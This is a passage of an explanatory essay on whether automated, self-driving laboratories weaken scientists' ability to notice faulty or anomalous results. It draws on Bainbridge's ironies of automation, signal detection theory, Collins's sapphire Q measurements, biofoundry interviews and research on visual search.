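# Whether automated experimentation erodes scientists' ability to notice anomalous results

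## Automated experiments and the ways an anomaly can be missed

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses an experiment, robots carry it out, and the software uses the result to choose the next one. Chemists, materials scientists and biologists use these laboratories to search through more recipes than anyone could try by hand. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) traces the design to Eve, a drug-screening robot from 2015. An earlier robot, Adam, chose and ran its own experiments on yeast genes, but it was meant to test explicit hypotheses, whereas Eve searched a large collection of compounds for promising drugs. According to *Democratization of autonomous chemical and materials research with self-driving labs* (Canty, Bennett and colleagues), self-driving laboratories differ from ordinary high-throughput automation mainly in that they select experiments and adapt methods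 along the way.

A scientist who weighs the powder, aligns the instrument and watches the reading settle has more chances to notice a problem than one who opens a table of finished results. Researchers disagree about whether people who work from the table also lose, or never gain, the ability to recognise a faulty result or a badly chosen experiment.

### One turn of the loop

Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery*, divide a self-driving laboratory into automated instruments, the AI that plans experiments, and the software that coordinates the two. Together they run a cycle of five steps: choose, make, measure, interpret, and choose again. For example, Möller, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *La Agente Óptima*, ran a small campaign on a platform called RAISE to find a mixture of ethanol and a detergent whose droplets would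 meet a surface at 65°. This contact angle measures how well a liquid wets a surface, and it is smaller when a droplet spreads out than when it beads up.

The software first chooses a mixture using Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses that model to pick the next setting to try. Lee and colleagues call the method the most widely adopted planner. A chemist working by hand makes the same choice from experience, the literature and what happened last time.

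Robots then make the mixture. Doing this by hand means weighing, pipetting, stirring and holding a temperature, and *Automation isn't automatic* (Christensen, Yunker and colleagues, 2021) notes that chemists spend hours on weighing alone. The paper also lists what goes wrong when machines take over: lines clog, air bubbles form, pumps that ran well with water become inaccurate with organic solvents, and magnetic stirrers mix poorly at the edges of a plate. A chemist working by hand would see many of these faults as they happened.

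RAISE photographs the droplet against a backlight, and an image program traces its outline and computes the angle, at about one measurement a minute. In the older practice, operators calibrate the instrument by hand, adjusting it and watching how it responds until they can trust its readings. By setting the lamp and focus themselves, they learn what a badly lit droplet looks like.

Interpretation turns the measurement into a statement about the sample, which on RAISE is a single number. The software updates its statistical model with that number and uses the model to choose the next experiment. A chemist at the bench would first have looked at the image or spectrum behind the number and decided whether to believe it.

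This last step went wrong in the RAISE campaign. The control program recorded every failed experiment as an angle of 180°, the worst possible value. When the optimizer suggested 60% ethanol, which the platform could not mix, the program entered 180°, and the next eight suggestions all stayed below 20% ethanol. Later, the backlight shifted slightly relative to the droplet and the image program lost the droplet's outline. As a result, two feasible mixtures, close to the best found so far, also went into the model as 180°. The experimentalist traced the failed readings to the backlight. The AI agent supervising the campaign had no data about the backlight, but it reviewed the results, identified the 180° convention as a mistake, and proposed treating failed readings as missing. This was a single short campaign, but it shows how an equipment fault can be recorded as a property of the mixture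 being tested.

People still build, stock and repair these laboratories. Christensen and colleagues describe that work as a long round of leaks, volume calibrations and rebuilding, which teaches people how equipment goes wrong. Some of this work is now being automated too. In *Self-Building Labs*, Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) present a system that designs, configures and operates its own set-up from a stated scientific goal. They tested it on a real synthesis of quantum dots, which are tiny semiconductor crystals.

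### How X-ray diffraction identifies a material

When the product is a solid, the usual way to find out which solid it is is X-ray diffraction. The atoms in a crystal repeat in regular layers. X-rays reflecting off successive layers reinforce one another only at angles where the extra distance travelled equals a whole number of wavelengths, a condition known as Bragg's law:

nλ = 2d sin θ

Here λ is the wavelength, d the spacing between layers, θ the angle between the beam and the layers, and n a whole number. A detector that sweeps through the angles therefore records a series of peaks. With the common copper X-ray source (λ = 1.54 ångströms, or ten-billionths of a metre), layers 3.00 ångströms apart give a peak about 29.8° from the incoming beam's direction, and widening the spacing by one percent moves the peak by about 0.3°. The positions of the peaks depend on the size and shape of the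 crystal's repeating unit, and their heights depend on which atoms sit where inside it. An analyst compares the pattern with those of known structures, usually by adjusting a model until its calculated pattern matches the measured one. A single crystal, as opposed to a powder, gives thousands of separate spots, from which software can work out the position of nearly every atom.

An X-ray pattern can closely match that of a known compound and still be misidentified. X-rays scatter off electrons, so elements next to each other in the periodic table look almost alike and hydrogen barely shows. Two compounds with the same arrangement of atoms and similar spacings give nearly the same pattern, and the peaks overlap in a powder that contains several compounds. A sample that sits slightly too high in its holder also shifts the peaks, which is one reason operators check the instrument against a standard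 of known spacing. The dispute over the A-Lab, a self-driving laboratory in Berkeley that makes inorganic powders, centred on identifications of this kind.

### Anomalies and the knowledge needed to recognise them

An anomaly is a result that differs from what a correct instrument, sample and theory would give. It can come from a fault or a discovery, and the two can look identical at first. In *Automating the practice of science*, Musslick, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) give the standard example of Alexander Fleming's contaminated culture dish. Mould had spoiled the dish by ordinary standards, but Fleming saw that it was killing the bacteria, which led to penicillin. King lists the ability to "distinguish a failed theory from a failed experiment" among the abilities that more autonomous systems will still have to acquire.

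Möller and colleagues encountered the problem in a second campaign, on a continuous-flow platform. The first experiment returned a yield of exactly zero, and the automatic analysis marked the measurement as passing. Either the reaction had made no product or the analysis had missed the product's signal. The operator asked the AI agent to investigate. The agent fetched the raw spectrum, estimated the noise, and confirmed that the instrument had run the intended scans. It found only baseline where the product's peak should have been, so the zero was real. In this case a person raised the doubt and the AI agent resolved it. "Noticing" therefore covers at least two acts, suspecting a result and finding out what is behind it, and automation need not affect both in the same way.

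Much of what makes scientists suspect a result is tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot fully write down and usually learn by practising beside someone skilled. Leonel da Silva, Du and Eyal (2026), in *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight*, mention how a pipette "feels" when something is off, and a sense of when to question an automated result. King, who is enthusiastic about automating science, still lists "tacit experimental understanding" among the areas where people remain superior. Both are expert opinions, and neither work measures how much such knowledge helps to catch faults.

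When this practice stops, people can lose a skill they once had (deskilling) or never gain it because automation took over the work that would have taught it (failure to acquire). Leonel da Silva and colleagues call both "deskilling" but describe them separately, writing that young scientists who grow up with self-driving laboratories may never develop a feel for instruments, while experienced ones will gradually lose theirs. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), which is about AI agents in general, also lists skill atrophy in existing experts and says that some users "may never develop the foundational skills".

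Deskilling and failure to acquire a skill require different evidence. Researchers can detect deskilling by testing the same people before and after a period of automated work. Detecting failure to acquire requires comparing newcomers who trained by hand with newcomers who did not. A laboratory staffed mostly by veterans could show no decline on the before-and-after test for years while its trainees learned very little.

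### Four reasons a flaw goes unnoticed

Some faults stop an automated experiment, so somebody comes to look. Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions*, observe that current designs often assume near-perfect automation, with robot arms that rely on every object being exactly in its place. They studied how people can step in by remote control when a transfer halts midway, a vial holder is missing or a gripper drops a vial. Faults are harder to notice when the run finishes and produces a plausible number. A scientist might accept such a number for at least four reasons.

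A scientist may miss an anomaly because the equipment never records it. In *AEGIS*, Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues (2026) describe the Opentrons OT-2, a low-cost pipetting robot common in academic laboratories. Machines that cost $100,000–$300,000 have sensors that record the pressure in each pipette and can detect a bubble or a short measure. The OT-2 has no such sensor, so it can dispense half the intended volume and log a normal run. Setty and colleagues added a camera and a detection program. In their live test, the standard setting caught three of five partial dispenses with red dye and three of five with yellow. It caught none of five with water, because a transparent liquid hardly shows from the front. An expert who had only that camera's pictures would also struggle to detect the partial dispenses of water.

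Scientists may also miss an anomaly because they don't have time to look at the data that contain it. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes a system from the company Ginkgo that can operate more than 100 pieces of equipment, handle plates of 384 samples and run experiments overnight. Setty and colleagues write that at such scales no human can audit every well. Möller and colleagues quote figures from another team's search for catalysts, in which people spent 34.7 hours reasoning about 160 experiments, or about 13 minutes each. An AI agent needed about one hour in total and ran experiments twice as fast, but it made silent reasoning errors that only human inspection caught. Automating the reasoning saves a laboratory those 13 minutes per experiment, but it also removes time in which someone might have spotted the errors.

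A person with both the signal and the time may still trust the machine too much. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it as one otherwise would. Leonel da Silva and colleagues cite psychological research in which people gave algorithmic advice more weight than it deserved. This bias could have let through the zero yield that the software had marked as passing if the operator had not asked about it.

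Finally, the person may look carefully, with an open mind, and still not recognise the flaw. Of these ways to miss an anomaly, only this one is a lack of skill, and even here automation may not have eroded any skill, because some flaws were always hard to see. For example, Setty and colleagues collected 11 robot protocols from the manufacturer's tutorials and protocol library. All were supposed to be correct, but two reused a pipette tip in a way that risked contamination.

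In all four cases, an outside observer sees only that a flawed result entered the record and nobody objected. In a closed loop, that result also influences the experiments that follow, so Musslick and colleagues warn that one error can set off a cascade that continues until someone corrects the system or switches it off. But even with an accurate count of missed faults, a laboratory would not know whether it needs a better sensor, fewer experiments per person, a more sceptical attitude or more practice at the bench.

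### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, which grew out of research on radar, offers a way to take some of these causes apart. Suppose a reviewer judges a set of results, some faulty and some sound. The hit rate is the share of faulty results that the reviewer calls suspect. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound results that the reviewer also calls suspect. Two quantities follow from these rates:

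d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(80%) is 0.84. Sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well a person can tell faulty results from sound ones, regardless of how readily they object. Someone who guesses has a d′ of zero. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence a person wants before calling a result suspect, so a higher value means more reluctance. The formulas assume that the evidence for faulty and for sound results follows two bell curves of equal width, which is an approximation.

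Compare a wary reviewer with a lenient one:

| | Wary reviewer | Lenient reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80% | 60% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 3% |
| z(hit rate) | 0.84 | 0.25 |
| z(false-alarm rate) | −1.28 | −1.88 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 2.12 | 2.13 |
| Criterion, c | 0.22 | 0.81 |

The lenient reviewer is as skilled as the wary one but misses twice as many faults, 40% against 20%. If 20 results in 1,000 are faulty, the wary reviewer catches 16 and raises about 98 false alarms, while the lenient reviewer catches 12 and raises about 29. If each alarm means repeating a day's work, a laboratory might reasonably prefer the lenient reviewer. People who move from an unreliable instrument to a reliable one might also become more lenient without forgetting how to spot faults.

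Reviewers who trust the software too much tend to adopt a stricter criterion, which makes them generally reluctant to object, but a reviewer who simply copies the software's verdicts will have its hit and false-alarm rates and therefore its d′. A reviewer who isn't shown the relevant signals or has too little time will have a lower d′, just as one who has lost skill would. A poor score on the job is therefore weak evidence of deskilling. The evidence is stronger when the reviewer had the raw data and enough time to study them, and when the score can be compared with an earlier one or with those of a similar group that trained by hand.

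## The case that scientists lose the skill when they stop working by hand

The argument that automation erodes scientists' ability to notice bad results has three premises:

1. Spotting a bad result depends partly on tacit knowledge, such as a sense of how an instrument behaves when something is wrong.
2. People gain this knowledge by doing experiments, and it fades when they stop.
3. Automation takes over the routine work that gives people practice, but leaves them to deal with the rare, hard failures that the machines cannot handle.

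If all three are true, the people responsible for catching a laboratory's hardest faults will slowly get worse at it, and their successors may never get good at it. This could happen even if nobody is careless or trusts the software too much.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), makes this argument about people who run automated industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers often automate a plant because they consider its operators unreliable, but they leave the operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate. In practice, the operators monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails.

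Taking over from an automated system requires skill with the controls. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new setting with a few well-judged actions, while a beginner overshoots and makes the output swing around its target. Bainbridge argues that the size and timing of these adjustments deteriorate without use, so an expert who has only monitored the plant for a long time may now control it like a beginner. Faults also become harder to diagnose, because a swinging output could come from a fault in the plant or from the operator's own poor adjustment. A scientist who rarely aligns an instrument would have the same trouble telling whether a strange reading came from a poor alignment.

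Taking over also requires knowledge of how the process behaves. According to Bainbridge, people recall such knowledge easily only if they use it often, and they develop it only by using it and seeing whether it worked. People taught it in a classroom without practical exercises understand and remember little of it. Bainbridge reports that by 1983 there was already concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, "which later generations of operators cannot be expected to have". In the terms used for laboratories, the former manual operators risk deskilling and the later generations risk failing to acquire the skill.

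Bainbridge considers monitoring close to impossible. Experiments on vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators also cannot check a computer's decisions one by one if it decides faster than they do and weighs more variables. They can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, even though the designers may have installed it because human judgement was not good enough. A chemist reviewing an optimizer's next suggestion is in much the same position.

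Bainbridge adds that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice in their normal work. The most reliable systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may therefore require the most spending on training. If this also holds for self-driving laboratories, today's are a poor place to look for skill loss, because people still have to fix problems such as dropped vials and clogged lines. The loss would appear once the equipment became dependable.

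The evidence in Bainbridge's paper is uneven. Bainbridge cites studies for the difference between experienced and inexperienced operators and for the limits of attention. For the claim that unused knowledge fades, Bainbridge asks readers to think of a school subject they once passed an exam in and have not thought about since.

Laboratories also differ from control rooms. Plant operators may have seconds or minutes to respond, while a scientist can usually take a day over an odd spectrum, although in a closed loop the software may have run several more experiments by then. Bainbridge concludes that people working without time pressure "can be impressive problem solvers". Scientists who only have to recognise a fault do not need an operator's fine timing at the controls, so Bainbridge's points about knowledge apply to them better than those about manual skill.

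### The argument applied to laboratories

Leonel da Silva and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to self-driving laboratories. They argue that even routine-looking work in chemistry draws on unwritten strategy, for example in deciding which reactive parts of a molecule to shield while changing another part. They also argue that excessive trust in software lets in systematic errors, which people who have lost their skill may not recognise until it is too late. Their article is an opinion piece with no new data. In its main example, the dispute over the A-Lab, outside chemists who still had the skill found the errors. The example therefore supports the claim that expertise matters but gives no evidence that anyone has lost it.

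DeBardeleben (2026), of Los Alamos National Laboratory, writes in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* that repeated contact with instruments, failed runs and imperfect data forms the background "against which an anomalous result registers as surprising". Someone who has sat through many noisy runs knows what ordinary noise looks like and can tell when a run is unusual. Junior scientists get much of this experience from work that senior colleagues delegate to them because it is tedious. If senior scientists delegate that work to software instead, junior scientists lose the training it gave them.

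*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) raises the same worry. It argues that AI systems cannot learn tacit knowledge or most failed experiments from published papers, because papers leave them out. After years of practice, a researcher may sense that data are suspiciously tidy or that a curve bends the wrong way, without being able to fully explain why. For instance, specialists in solid battery electrolytes know that some published conductivity figures reflect the shape of the sample rather than the material itself.

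Bisht and colleagues warn that AI could deskill junior researchers. Expertise is missing from papers because people acquire it by doing experiments, so a world that handed research tasks wholesale to AI "would, sooner or later, stop producing expert humans". People would then have to accept an AI system's unexpected results on trust, because nobody would be able to judge them. The warning comes in an appendix that Bisht and colleagues call speculative, and it assumes that AI systems will continue to lack the knowledge that people stop acquiring. They cite one result that makes this assumption less certain. In 2016, a model trained on one laboratory's archive of failed syntheses chose better conditions for making new vanadium selenites than experienced chemists did, so laboratories can evidently record at least some of what people learn from failed experiments.

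Scientists have lost many skills without obvious harm to science. Resnik, Hosseini and Hauswald (2026), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values*, worry that researchers who rely on AI will get worse at evaluating evidence and scrutinising methods. But they point out that scientists and mathematicians used to be good with slide rules, and that before printing people could memorise long texts. People gained other skills as these disappeared. Resnik and colleagues therefore ask which skills are indispensable for research. To show that bench experience is indispensable, its defenders need cases in which it exposed an error that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

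### How Glasgow learned to distrust a steady reading

The sociologist Harry Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, describes such a case in detail. Physicists building gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors made of a material that, once struck, rings for a very long time. The quality factor, Q, measures this. If a crystal vibrates f times a second, its ringing falls to half its original amplitude after a time

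t = Q ln 2 / (πf)

The sapphire samples vibrated about 40,000 times a second. At that frequency, the ringing takes about 37 minutes to halve if Q is 400 million, and less than two minutes if Q is 20 million.

For about 20 years, a group at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 400 million for sapphire. Until the summer of 1999, nobody elsewhere had measured more than about 50 million, and some Western physicists doubted the Russian figures.

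The experimenter hangs a small sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, makes it vibrate with an electric field, and uses a laser to track the vibrations as they die away. Energy can leak out through the thread, its clamp or the remaining air, but almost nothing can add energy by accident. A poor set-up therefore gives a Q (quality factor) that is too low. It can give the same low value repeatedly, with no warning of an error, so the value looks like a property of sapphire.

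A group from Glasgow University spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Russian physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. Checkhov returned in the summer of 1999, and after another week the group measured a Q of more than 100 million, the first such measurement in the West.

Collins counts as tacit even what scientists could write down but do not. He divides tacit knowledge into five kinds, which he assigns only roughly to the details of this case:

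| Kind of tacit knowledge | Why it stays out of papers | In the sapphire measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | Scientists keep it to themselves, or journals have no room for it | How good a vacuum the trial runs need |
| Mismatched salience | Each group attends to different variables, so nobody asks the right question | How short to make the thread |
| Ostensive | People can show it but cannot describe it | How much grease the thread needs |
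| Unrecognised | People do something important without realising it | Parts of the choice of thread and clamp |
| Uncognised | People can do it without knowing how, as when they speak their native language | None, because both groups already shared it |

The grease shows how far this knowledge was from a written procedure. A thin film of fat between thread and crystal reduces friction, but too much makes the crystal wobble and too little makes the thread stick and slip. Checkhov sometimes applied the grease by running the thread across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow physicists copied him and found that only some of them had suitable skin, so they recorded in their notebooks whose grease they used on each run. When one run gave a slightly low value, the experimenter looked at the band of grease left on the crystal and told Collins there probably hadn't been quite enough.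 Collins reports no test of this diagnosis.

The leader of the Glasgow group thought the most important lesson was patience. Earlier, if several runs in a morning had given the same Q, the group would have been "tempted to say that was the Q". Checkhov would make tiny changes to the set-up for days before he believed such a figure. Scientists normally trust repeated measurements that agree, but here the agreement might mean only that the same leak was present every time. The Glasgow physicists learned to suspect this by working beside Checkhov.

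This is good evidence that practical experience can expose a plausible but wrong result, and that people can acquire such experience from one another at the bench. But the same story also shows the limits of experience. After his first visit, Checkhov left behind a piece of sapphire that he believed to be of high quality. The Glasgow group spent three weeks on it, tried 20 ways of hanging it, and never got above about 20 million. Despite their skill, they could not tell whether the crystal or the set-up was at fault. They found out only when they wrote to Checkhov, who checked the Moscow notebooks and found that the sapphire was not as good as he had said.

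Collins also writes that scientists can come to understand their tacit knowledge and write it down, and that "turnkey" equipment can replace the craft altogether. He thought the sapphire measurement was heading that way. An Australian group had reported repeating the Russian result independently, using tungsten wire. Self-driving laboratories mostly run already standardised methods, so the knowledge Collins describes should matter more for new measurements than for routine ones. His study does not cover scientists who stop practising, so it cannot show whether their knowledge fades.

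### What biofoundry users say they have lost

In *Creativity in the BioFoundry*, Tian and Sterman (2026) asked people who had moved from the bench to automation what had changed. A biofoundry is a highly automated biology laboratory, and about 40 exist worldwide. Tian and Sterman interviewed three biofoundry founders, two automation engineers and four users. Of these nine people, seven worked in universities and two in industry. Each interview lasted about an hour over Zoom and focused on moments of uncertainty, breakdown and decision. They coded the transcripts and grouped the codes into themes. They were studying creativity and did not measure how many faults anyone caught.

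Several interviewees described warning signs that had disappeared. One user could once tell that a yeast culture had failed when he opened the incubator, because it smelled of "garbage" instead of "beer". He also judged a purification by the colour of the cells and how tightly they had packed in the centrifuge tube. Other interviewees judged a culture by its colour or density. In a biofoundry, robots handle the cultures and the scientist may see only the data at the end. By then it is harder to tell whether a failure came from the incubation, the design or somebody knocking something over. Another user said a failed culture can waste two weeks.

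The founder of a university biofoundry gave an example of how bench experience could help even without such signs. At the bench, he heats bacteria by putting their plate into a water bath. The robot instead sets the plate on a metal heating block. The plates come from another company and do not fit the block snugly, so an air gap may remain underneath. If the experiment failed the first time on the robot, he said, one of his first questions would be whether the plate had really reached 42 degrees. Tian and Sterman point out that the logs would show the correct temperature setting. The fault was hypothetical, but the example shows how knowledge from the bench could lead someone to doubt a normal-looking log. A temperature sensor inside the plate would answer the question, but someone would first have to realise that one was needed.

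Tian and Sterman also report a worry that biologists who lose these senses may become "fragile scientists", without the intuition to spot a failure before it wastes a week of work. They do not attribute the phrase to a particular interviewee or describe anyone this has happened to. The worry is a prediction, and it is the only part of the interviews that directly concerns scientists failing to acquire the skill.

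The head of a commercial biofoundry disagreed. He sees designing the experiment and analysing the data as the scientific part of the work, and the rest as execution. He said a long apprenticeship at the bench can lead scientists to equate their value with what they can do by hand. He accepted that automation requires a different mentality, and said "the goal of building a car" is not to make people feel they are still riding a horse. He also described faults that are easier to see in the data than at the bench. When a pipette fails, for example, the recorded pressure drops sharply, and anyone can identify the pipette from the trace.

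He has a commercial interest in this view, but the pipette example is fair. But he added that his customers generally do not look at all the data they have. Instead, they complain to their account manager, and his staff find the fault. The founder of an academic biofoundry likewise said that automation shifts much of the responsibility for making an experiment work from the researcher to whoever manages the facility. At one biofoundry, only the core staff may troubleshoot, because a mistake could put a million-dollar machine out of service for weeks. A few specialists at these places now get most of the practice that Bainbridge considered essential. They may become very good at recognising a failing pipette while knowing less than the researcher about what the biological result should look like.

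Researchers using these biofoundries still do some bench work. Two of the founders said that users get a protocol working by hand before programming the robots to repeat it. As long as that continues, users will get at least some practice with each new method. They would miss that practice if they began by adapting a protocol that already ran on the robots, or if software wrote the protocol for them.

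### Whether people without bench experience catch fewer faults

The interviews show that people value bench experience, but not that they catch fewer faults without it. An interviewee remembers the culture that smelled wrong and turned out to be contaminated, but not the contaminated cultures that smelled fine, so recollections may make smell seem more reliable than it was. Some problems were never visible at the bench. The user who missed the smell of yeast also said that the answer to the scientific question comes from data that arrive later, whoever did the pipetting.

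Much of what the nine interviewees had lost was information rather than ability. A biologist who can no longer smell the incubator would presumably still recognise a bad culture by its smell if someone opened the door. A camera, a gas sensor or a walk to the machine might restore the missing information without retraining. A biologist who had lost the ability would not recognise the smell even with the door open, and none of the nine described that happening to them.

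For *Beyond the Desk*, Hou, Cheng and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who do hands-on laboratory or field work and have 2 to 28 years of experience. They doubted that AI could match the tacit knowledge of human experts. In fusion research, for example, scientists can tell by touch that some tiny fuel capsules are not right. Most interviewees preferred tools that kept track of tasks and documents to ones that did the work for them. They had all kept working by hand, so their views cannot show what happens to people who stop.

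Surveys of scientists' caution do not show whether they are losing the skill. Leonel da Silva and colleagues cite one by the publisher Wiley, in which the share of researchers using AI rose from 45% in 2024 to 62% in 2025, and the share worried about AI systems making things up rose from 51% to 64%. More worry may make researchers readier to call a result suspect without making them better at telling anomalous results from ordinary ones.

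None of these works measured how well scientists catch faults before and after a laboratory automates. A search found no study that did, though one may exist. Researchers have measured skill loss among some doctors and pilots, and crystallographers have complained of lost expertise in their own field, but neither fact establishes whether people who run a self-driving laboratory get worse at catching faults.

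The most closely related experiment, described in *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), tested how access to information affects reviewers' ability to find errors. The developers of an AI system for computational research deliberately inserted errors into its work and asked reviewers to find them. Reviewers with what the developers call audit access found an average of 3.50 errors each, compared with 0.25 for reviewers who had only the paper and the code. The study was preliminary and involved no physical experiments, but the fourteenfold difference suggests that what reviewers can inspect may matter a great deal.

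Scientists with bench experience can also reject an anomaly that turns out to be a discovery. Bisht and colleagues recall that in 1982 Dan Shechtman saw a diffraction pattern with five-fold symmetry, which the accepted theory ruled out for periodic crystals. Other scientists were hostile to the finding for several years. The pattern came from a new class of solids, quasicrystals, and the discovery won Shechtman a Nobel Prize 29 years after the observation. Bisht and colleagues argue that a statistical model would probably have discarded the pattern, but human experts rejected it before self-driving laboratories existed.

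Scientists in laboratories without robots could also lose the skill. Hou and colleagues note that graduate students, postdocs and technicians often do much of the hands-on work, while senior scientists spend more time at a desk. Many professors who judge whether a student's result is believable may therefore have done little bench work for years. If disuse erodes the ability to spot a bad result, these professors should be worse at it than they once were, unless judging other people's data is enough practice to maintain it. Researchers could test this by giving the same faulty and sound data to professors who have left the bench and to equally experienced colleagues who still work there.

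## The case that noticing moves to data and software, and may improve

Scientists who favour automation can accept that people will no longer smell the incubator and still expect laboratories to catch more faults than before. They can argue that people were never reliable at noticing anomalies, that machines record signals people cannot sense, and that scientists with less routine work have time to learn to read those records. King counts working without fatigue among the strengths of AI systems and expects them to make science more systematic and reproducible, but warns that they could also "automate error".

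### How often people miss what is in front of them

Yanai and Lercher (2020), in *A hypothesis is a liability*, tested whether students with a hypothesis in mind would overlook something else in their data. They invented body mass indexes and daily step counts for 1,786 people so that a plot of one against the other showed a gorilla waving. Some students had to test three hypotheses, such as whether women who walked more had a lower body mass index, and then add anything else they could conclude. The others received no hypotheses and just reported their conclusions.

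Of the 19 students with hypotheses, 14 missed the gorilla (74%), compared with 5 of the 14 without (36%). These counts come from *Redefine Statistical Significance XIX*, a post on the Bayesian Spectacles blog by Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and Quentin Gronau of the University of Amsterdam. Yanai and Lercher write that students without a hypothesis were almost five times more likely to find the gorilla, but that figure is an odds ratio. Of the students without a hypothesis, 64% found it, compared with 26% of those with one, so they were about two and a half times as likely to find it. Wagenmakers and Gronau calculated that the counts are about six times more probable if having a hypothesis makes students more likely to miss the gorilla than if it makes no difference. Someone who had thought both equally likely should now be about 86% confident that the effect exists, though it could be large or tiny.

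The wording of the task may have helped the students without hypotheses. According to the blog post *Your AI can't see gorillas* (chi-raag, 2025), their instructions included "Examine the data appropriately! What do you notice?", which could itself prompt someone to plot the data.

Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021), in *The data-hypothesis relationship*, objected that finding an irrelevant gorilla is nothing like making a discovery. A meteorologist who overlooks a gorilla-shaped cloud has missed nothing about the weather. They compared the experiment to a magician's misdirection, because people always miss countless things they are not looking for. In an earlier study they cite, 83% of expert radiologists searching lung scans for nodules missed a gorilla 48 times the size of a nodule. Felin and colleagues presume that the radiologists would have found it if asked to look for anything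 unusual.

Yanai and Lercher (2021) replied in *The data-hypothesis conversation* that distraction was exactly what they had set out to test. They used the gorilla only to see whether students had plotted the data, and scientists need plots to find clusters and outliers. Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021) answered in *Data bias* that data look odd only to someone with a theory. Their example is an electric current in the heart that its discoverers nicknamed "funny". Many currents behave the same way, and this one seemed strange only because the accepted model of heart rhythm predicted something else.

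This dispute is useful to a laboratory for what it shows about plotting. Many of the students with hypotheses never plotted the data, so they missed the gorilla through habit rather than poor eyesight. The experiment supports the claim that people overlook obvious things, but it is also evidence against automation that delivers a single number. A scientist who receives only the best recipe from an optimizer has even less reason to plot the data than those students had.

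People can also notice an anomaly and explain it away. In the 1990s the psychologist Kevin Dunbar attended the meetings of several molecular biology laboratories and recorded how the scientists discussed their results. More than half of the results were unexpected, and the scientists usually blamed the method first. They took a surprise more seriously when it persisted after they had changed the method, and colleagues at the meetings often suggested explanations that the experimenter had not considered. Blaming the method first is sensible if most surprises are faults, though it can delay a discovery. But these scientists recognised that the results were unexpected, so Dunbar's observations only weakly support the idea that people at the bench fail to notice anomalies.

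Stronger support comes from research on rare targets. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search artificial X-rays of baggage for forbidden objects. When only 1% of bags contained such an object, rather than 50%, the share of objects that people missed rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the same effect. It occurs even when the target stays in view. A mammogram, for example, stays on the screen until the reader moves on, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. Targets are also rare in breast screening, where only three or four women in every 1,000 have cancer.

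A scientist watching for anomalies has a harder task, because an anomaly can take many forms. *How did I miss that?* describes an experiment in which 12 people searched for both specific objects and anything in certain broad categories at the same time. When objects from the broad categories were rarer, people missed 37.5% of them but only 5% of the specific objects. The experiment modelled incidental findings in radiology, such as a tumour on a scan ordered for another reason.

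Wolfe and colleagues also tried seven remedies, including making people search in pairs and forcing them to slow down. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that the only one that helped was inserting bursts of trials with frequent targets and telling people how they had done. This remedy also increased false alarms, which suggests that people had partly become more willing to report a target (a lower criterion) rather than better at telling targets from other things. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) tested 60 people on searches where targets were present 10% or 50% of the time, and traced most misses of rare targets to mind wandering.

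These findings show that human checking is a poor final safeguard. They leave open whether bench experience helps, because none of the experiments compared people who had it with people who did not. Automation could also make the problem worse, because faults become rarer as equipment becomes more dependable, and the people reviewing the results will probably miss a larger share of them.

### How a laboratory detects faults automatically

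Software does not get bored, so it can apply the same check to every step. One common method compares each run with runs that went well. A program stores, say, the pressure in a pipette at each moment of many good runs, and works out the mean m(t) and the standard deviation s(t). For a new reading x(t) it calculates

z(t) = [x(t) − m(t)] / s(t)

and raises an alarm if z goes beyond a chosen limit. A clogged tip, for example, makes the pressure fall further than usual as the pipette draws up liquid. The limit works like a reviewer's criterion. If sound readings follow a bell curve, 0.27% of them lie more than three standard deviations from the mean, so checking one reading per well on a 384-well plate produces about one false alarm per plate. A limit of four standard deviations produces about one every 40 plates, but lets through more of the small faults.

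Cameras can check steps that other sensors don't detect. LIRA, a module that Zhou and colleagues described in 2025, has a robot photograph its work and uses a vision-language model, which handles images and text, to judge whether the step succeeded. The robot can then correct an error before continuing. *BioMARS* (2025), a robotic system for biology, compares camera images with a library of 23 actions to identify the current step in less than a second. The program in *A Passive AI System for Verifying Physical State on Automated Liquid Handlers* (2026) checks whether the plates and reservoirs on a pipetting robot are where the protocol requires.

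*LabApprentice* (2026) shows how such software can take over the monitoring that Bainbridge thought close to impossible for people. While a robot held a hydrogel at fixed conditions for two hours, an AI agent wrote a program to read the instrument's display. The program classified 7,388 camera frames and flagged 216 of them, or about 3%, which the agent then inspected. In the same task, the agent noticed that a lid was missing from its mould. It had thought the robot was holding the lid, but it found the lid on the bench in the camera images, picked it up again and tested the grip before moving on.

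Control samples check the whole chain from pipette to detector, because the laboratory already knows what result they should give. Biologists often put a few wells that should react (positive controls) and a few that should not (negative controls) on each plate, and calculate

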